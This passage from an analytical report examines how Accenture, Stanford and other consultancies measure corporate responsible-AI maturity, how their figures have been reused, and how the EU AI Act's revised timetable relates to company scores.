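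The recommendation also appears in the definition of maturity. According to Accenture, a company at stage 4 has fully operationalised its responsible AI efforts "as a platform". A company that used every safeguard across all its relevant systems, but ran them through separate tools, might not fit that description. The survey didn't compare companies that have a platform with companies that don't, though Accenture may sincerely believe that a platform works best.

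### The case for presenting governance as a source of value

Companies may spend more on safeguards if they expect a return. *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (2023) cites earlier research in which organisations struggled to justify the time and cost of ethical design without a return, and proposes a framework for estimating it. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues report that in PwC's 2024 survey of American executives, the top reason for forgoing responsible AI measures was the inability to quantify their benefits. Even a rough estimate might help a risk officer get a budget approved, and the public would benefit from the safeguards whether or not they raised revenue.

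Some return is also plausible. Testing a model for errors should make the product better, and Grabmeier, in *Responsible AI practices help companies create value*, reports that company officials in an American survey ranked product quality as the area that gained most from responsible AI, above lower legal risk. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation* (2025) uses 2,452 transcripts of earnings calls from S&P 500 companies instead of a survey. It finds that companies whose top managers paid more attention to responsible AI produced more patents, and more influential ones. But it measures how much managers talk about responsible AI, not whether their companies practise it, and it counts patents rather than revenue. EY found that respondents with real-time monitoring of AI were 34% more likely to see improvements in revenue growth, which could simply mean that well-run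 companies do both. PwC's estimate of up to 3.5% more revenue comes from a simulation of hypothetical companies.

Companies that took the argument literally would neglect the safeguards that don't pay. Song and colleagues found that accuracy failures hurt a company's value most and fairness failures least. An executive who funds responsible AI only for its return would therefore have little reason to pay for bias testing, however much a biased system harmed the people it rejected.

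Accenture could get better evidence by having outsiders verify the safeguards at a group of companies, then tracking their AI-related revenue for several years alongside that of companies with similar AI spending and weaker governance. A large company could also introduce its safeguards in some divisions before others, in random order, and compare the results. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) has already matched 1,901 incidents to companies' securities filings, and suggests linking them to fines, lawsuits and stock returns next. Whether the promise of revenue makes companies invest more is a separate question. Researchers could test this fairly easily by presenting the business case to some executives and the compliance case to others, then comparing the budgets they approve.

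## How the figures have been used since 2025

Accenture and Stanford repeated their survey in January and February 2025, with 1,500 companies. The main results came out that September in the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a playbook for business and government leaders. Accenture was the Forum's "knowledge partner" on the project, and its chief responsible AI officer co-signed the foreword.

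### The World Economic Forum's playbook

The Forum starts from the finding that less than 1% of organisations have fully operationalised responsible AI "in a comprehensive and anticipatory manner". It argues that this gap undermines trust in AI and proposes nine "plays" to close it, such as appointing AI governance leaders and making responsible design the default. Each play has separate actions for companies and governments, and those for governments include incentives such as preference in public procurement, tax breaks and grants. The figure is therefore now used in arguments about public policy as well as company budgets.

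The "less than 1%" are the companies at stage 4, which Accenture calls the pioneer stage. The Forum sets the two years side by side:

| Stage | 2024 (1,000 companies) | 2025 (1,500 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (principles) | 8% | 14% |
| 2 (program) | 78% | 67% |
| 3 (practice) | 14% | 19% |
| 4 (pioneer) | 0% | less than 1% |

The Forum mentions the rise at stage 3 in its text, but not the slightly larger one at stage 1. Companies moved away from the middle in both directions. A change in the regional mix doesn't explain this, because weighting the 2025 results by the 2024 regional shares gives almost the same figures. Accenture may have screened companies differently in 2025. In 2024 it removed those with no responsible AI initiatives, and a looser rule the next year would have put more companies at stage 1.

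If the Forum rounded its percentages in the usual way, its breakdown by sector implies that 13 or 14 companies reached stage 4. Oddly, about 32% of Latin American companies are at stage 3 or 4, compared with 14% of North American ones. Only 104 Latin American companies took part, and Reuel and colleagues had already warned that national culture may affect how executives use the scales.

The World Economic Forum's *Research reveals 9 essential plays to govern AI responsibly* (2025), an article promoting the playbook, cites another figure from the survey, that 81% of companies "remain in nascent stages", without giving the survey's date or sample. The 81% are the companies at stages 1 and 2, and some of them have done a good deal. For example, a company that scores 75 for governance and 60 for generative AI, and has half of its relevant safeguards in full use, would average about 62, which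 is just inside stage 2 on the boundaries that the 2024 results imply.

### Stanford's AI Index

Stanford's AI Index, a yearly report on AI, has used both rounds of the survey. Anka Reuel, who led the academic paper on the first round, wrote the Index's chapters on responsible AI in 2024 and 2025. The Index therefore republishes the same research and doesn't independently confirm it.

Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, published results for individual safeguards before the full study came out. Among companies that considered privacy and data risks relevant, 90% had fully operationalised at least one of six data governance measures. The average was 2.2, and fewer than 0.6% had all six. If each company had a 2.2 in 6 chance of having any given measure, independently of the others, about 0.2% would have all six, so the tiny share partly reflects how strict the test is. (At least one of the chapter's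 cybersecurity figures must be wrong, since it gives a global average of 1.94 measures but regional averages of 2.24 or more.)

Reuel (2025) took most of the data on companies in *Responsible AI* from a McKinsey survey of 759 respondents and used the second Accenture survey for a shorter section on change over time. Reuel wrote that organisational maturity had advanced notably while operational maturity lagged behind.

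In the first round, in 2024, 88% of executives agreed that developers of foundation models would be responsible for mitigating all the associated risks. In the second, in 2025, executives had to choose between two statements, one assigning the risks of generative AI to the models' providers and the other to their users. About 53% leaned towards the providers and 47% towards the users. Opinion may have shifted a little in a year, but most of the difference probably comes from the change in wording.

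Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), in the 2026 edition of the Index, reports in its highlights that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. Several of the earlier figures that the highlights use for comparison match the McKinsey survey, so the Index seems to rely mainly on McKinsey for its trends.

### Old answers in new publications

In 2025 Accenture also published *Leapfrog with responsible AI*, a report for business leaders in Asia Pacific. Its summary states that only 1% of companies in the region have fully operationalised responsible AI. The companies answered the survey between January and March 2024, according to a note at the back of the report. The 1% refers only to operational maturity, and Accenture later gives it as "less than 1%". Asian companies made up 22% of the sample, or about 220, so the figure represents roughly two companies.

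Accenture's figure of a 27% loss of market value after a major AI incident is an average of executives' guesses, as is the global figure of 24%. The report also cites the rise in fully operationalised governance from 31% to 76% as proof that structured efforts "deliver results". But having a governance model is the effort itself, and the surveys didn't measure whether it resulted in fewer harmful systems.

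The clearest example of old figures being presented as current is in *How public-safety leaders can build trust in AI agents*, published in April 2026. Slessor, Tang and Connolly (2026) write that "just 40% of public-safety organizations today" assign a specific team to respond to AI cybersecurity incidents, and that 36% have processes for assessing the security of their AI tools. They attribute both figures to "our previous research" and link to Accenture's 2024 report. The figures therefore date from early 2024, before most organisations had any AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to secure. Connolly would have known the survey's date, having also co-written the academic paper on it. Only about 60 organisations in the 2024 sample provided public services of any kind. Even if all of them worked in public safety, the margin of error on the 40% would be about 12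 percentage points either way.

Within weeks of the playbook's publication, *New Playbook Offers Guidelines on Advancing Transformative Responsible AI* (Alleyne, 2025) repeated its main figure, 1%, without the original details. It introduces the figure with "research shows" and applies it to organisations that are adopting responsible AI and reporting benefits from it. The Forum had applied it to all the companies surveyed.

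Accenture's 2026 publications on public safety and on AI in the UK contain no third round of the index. For *Widespread AI Adoption in the UK Has Yet to Scale* (2026), Accenture surveyed 510 business leaders in the UK and Ireland and, with the polling company YouGov, 1,891 employees in the UK. The results concern productivity and readiness. For example, 58% of executives said their organisation was not ready to connect AI agents to its core systems, and 24% of workers found AI tools for themselves. Governance comes under "safety and security", one of five areas in which Accenture recommends changes. Accenture also gave "maturity" a new meaning, grouping organisations by whether AI was embedded in their operations, delivered measurable value and had spread across the business, so a company with weak safeguards could reach the top group.

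### The headline figures side by side

| Figure | When | Sample | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2022 study | 850 executives | Companies fully prepared for AI regulation, or with all key elements of responsible AI in operation (accounts differ) |
| 2% | Published May 2024 | Not stated | Companies that have "fully operationalized responsible AI across their organizations" |
| 0% | Early 2024 | 1,000 companies | Pioneers on the average of three maturity scores |
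| 1% | Early 2024 | About 220 Asian companies | Pioneers on operational maturity only |
| Less than 1% | Autumn 2024 | 1,009 executives | Organisations that felt fully prepared for new AI laws over five years |
| Less than 1% | Early 2025 | 1,500 companies | Pioneers on the overall maturity index |

In the first column, the 6% and the autumn 2024 figure at least partly concern readiness for laws, and the others concern companies' practices, so the column as a whole does not show that companies have become much less responsible since 2022. Only the 0% from early 2024 and the last row use the same index, and they show a very slight rise.

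The choice of score affects the share of companies at the top level more than the year does. In early 2024 that share ranged from 0% to 8.9% across the scores, and an article could correctly quote any of these figures as the survey's share of "fully mature" companies.

Accenture confirms the 2% in its press release of May 2024 but names no survey. The figure best matches the score for generative AI, on which 7% of Asia Pacific companies and 1% of those elsewhere reached the top stage in early 2024, or about 2% of the whole sample. If this is the source, Accenture presented a result about generative AI as one about responsible AI as a whole.

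### What other firms found

McKinsey, PwC, EY and BCG also sell advice on AI and publish similar surveys. Their results are often more favorable to companies than Accenture's.

PwC (2025) surveyed 310 American business leaders in autumn 2025, and 61% placed their organisations in the top two of four stages. Accenture's index from the start of that year put 14% of North American companies in its top two. PwC's respondents named their own stage, whereas Accenture calculated it from detailed answers, and PwC also included smaller companies. Even with these differences, a gap of 47 percentage points is large for two surveys of largely the same market within a year.

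EY reported in 2025 that companies had implemented an average of seven out of nine responsible AI measures. In the Stanford survey the year before, about a third of the safeguards were in full use. Companies may have made progress, but "implemented" is also an easier standard than full use, since a measure that only one department uses might qualify.

EY also asked the 975 executives it surveyed to identify the right controls for five AI risks. On average, only 12% answered correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY decided which answers were right, but the result doesn't depend on how executives described their companies. It is also a reason to doubt the other surveys, because executives who can't match controls to risks may not know which controls their company fully uses. BCG's *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity*, from 2021, gives another reason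 for doubt, because 55% of organisations believed their responsible AI was more mature than BCG judged it to be.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. The average maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-level scale. About 30% of organisations reached level three or higher in strategy, in governance and in controls for AI agents. McKinsey concludes that technical and risk management capabilities are advancing while oversight lags behind. Accenture and Stanford found the reverse, with governance well ahead of technical safeguards. Both could be right, since the surveys cover different companies, but the order more likely depends on how each firm scores the answers. A company would spend its next budget on testing if it acted on Accenture's result and on oversight if it acted on McKinsey's.

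The surveys differ even more on incidents. McKinsey found that roughly 8% of organisations had experienced an AI-related incident, while 99% of organisations in EY's survey reported financial losses from AI-related risks. The risk EY's respondents named most often was non-compliance with AI regulations, which many companies would not record as an incident.

The three firms agree more about the obstacles. Half of PwC's respondents named difficulty turning principles into routine processes as a main barrier, and nearly 60% of McKinsey's named gaps in knowledge and training. Accenture also sees putting policy into practice as the main problem. McKinsey and Accenture both report modest progress over the past year, which makes it more believable that practices are improving but doesn't show by how much.

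### The EU AI Act's timetable and what a score can't tell a company

The EU changed the AI Act's deadlines in July 2026 with an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the position in December 2026 is as follows:

- **Since February 2025:** the Act's first prohibitions and its requirement on AI literacy apply.
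- **Since August 2025:** the rules for general-purpose AI models apply.
- **Since 2 August 2026:** most other rules apply, including transparency duties, and authorities can enforce the rules already in effect.
- **Since 2 December 2026:** new bans apply to AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Certain providers whose systems were on the market before August must now also meet the transparency rules for AI-generated content.
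- **From 2 December 2027:** the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply.
- **From 2 August 2028:** the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply.

Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The amendment gave companies 16 more months to prepare for the rules for these systems, so a readiness figure from 2022 or 2024 refers to an outdated timetable.

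A company's duties under the Act depend on the particular system and the company's role in relation to it. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists the roles as provider, deployer, importer and distributor. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is normally a deployer. If it sells its own tool to other banks, it is a provider and must put the tool through a conformity assessment before selling it.

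A maturity score describes the company as a whole, so it can't show whether any one system is legal. A retailer with 40 AI systems might score 90, but if one of them screens job applicants without the human oversight that the Act will require from December 2027, the retailer will then be breaking the law. A high score doesn't make a prohibited use legal either. Some of the measures that Accenture counts, such as carbon impact statements, also go beyond what the Act requires of most companies.

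The individual answers are more useful to a compliance team than the total score. They can show whether the company keeps a list of its AI systems, whether someone assesses the risks of each one, and whether its contracts require suppliers to provide technical documentation. Without a list of its AI systems, a company can't know which of the Act's duties it has. Even with a list, its lawyers need to establish the company's role, the risk category and the date from which each duty applies for each system.
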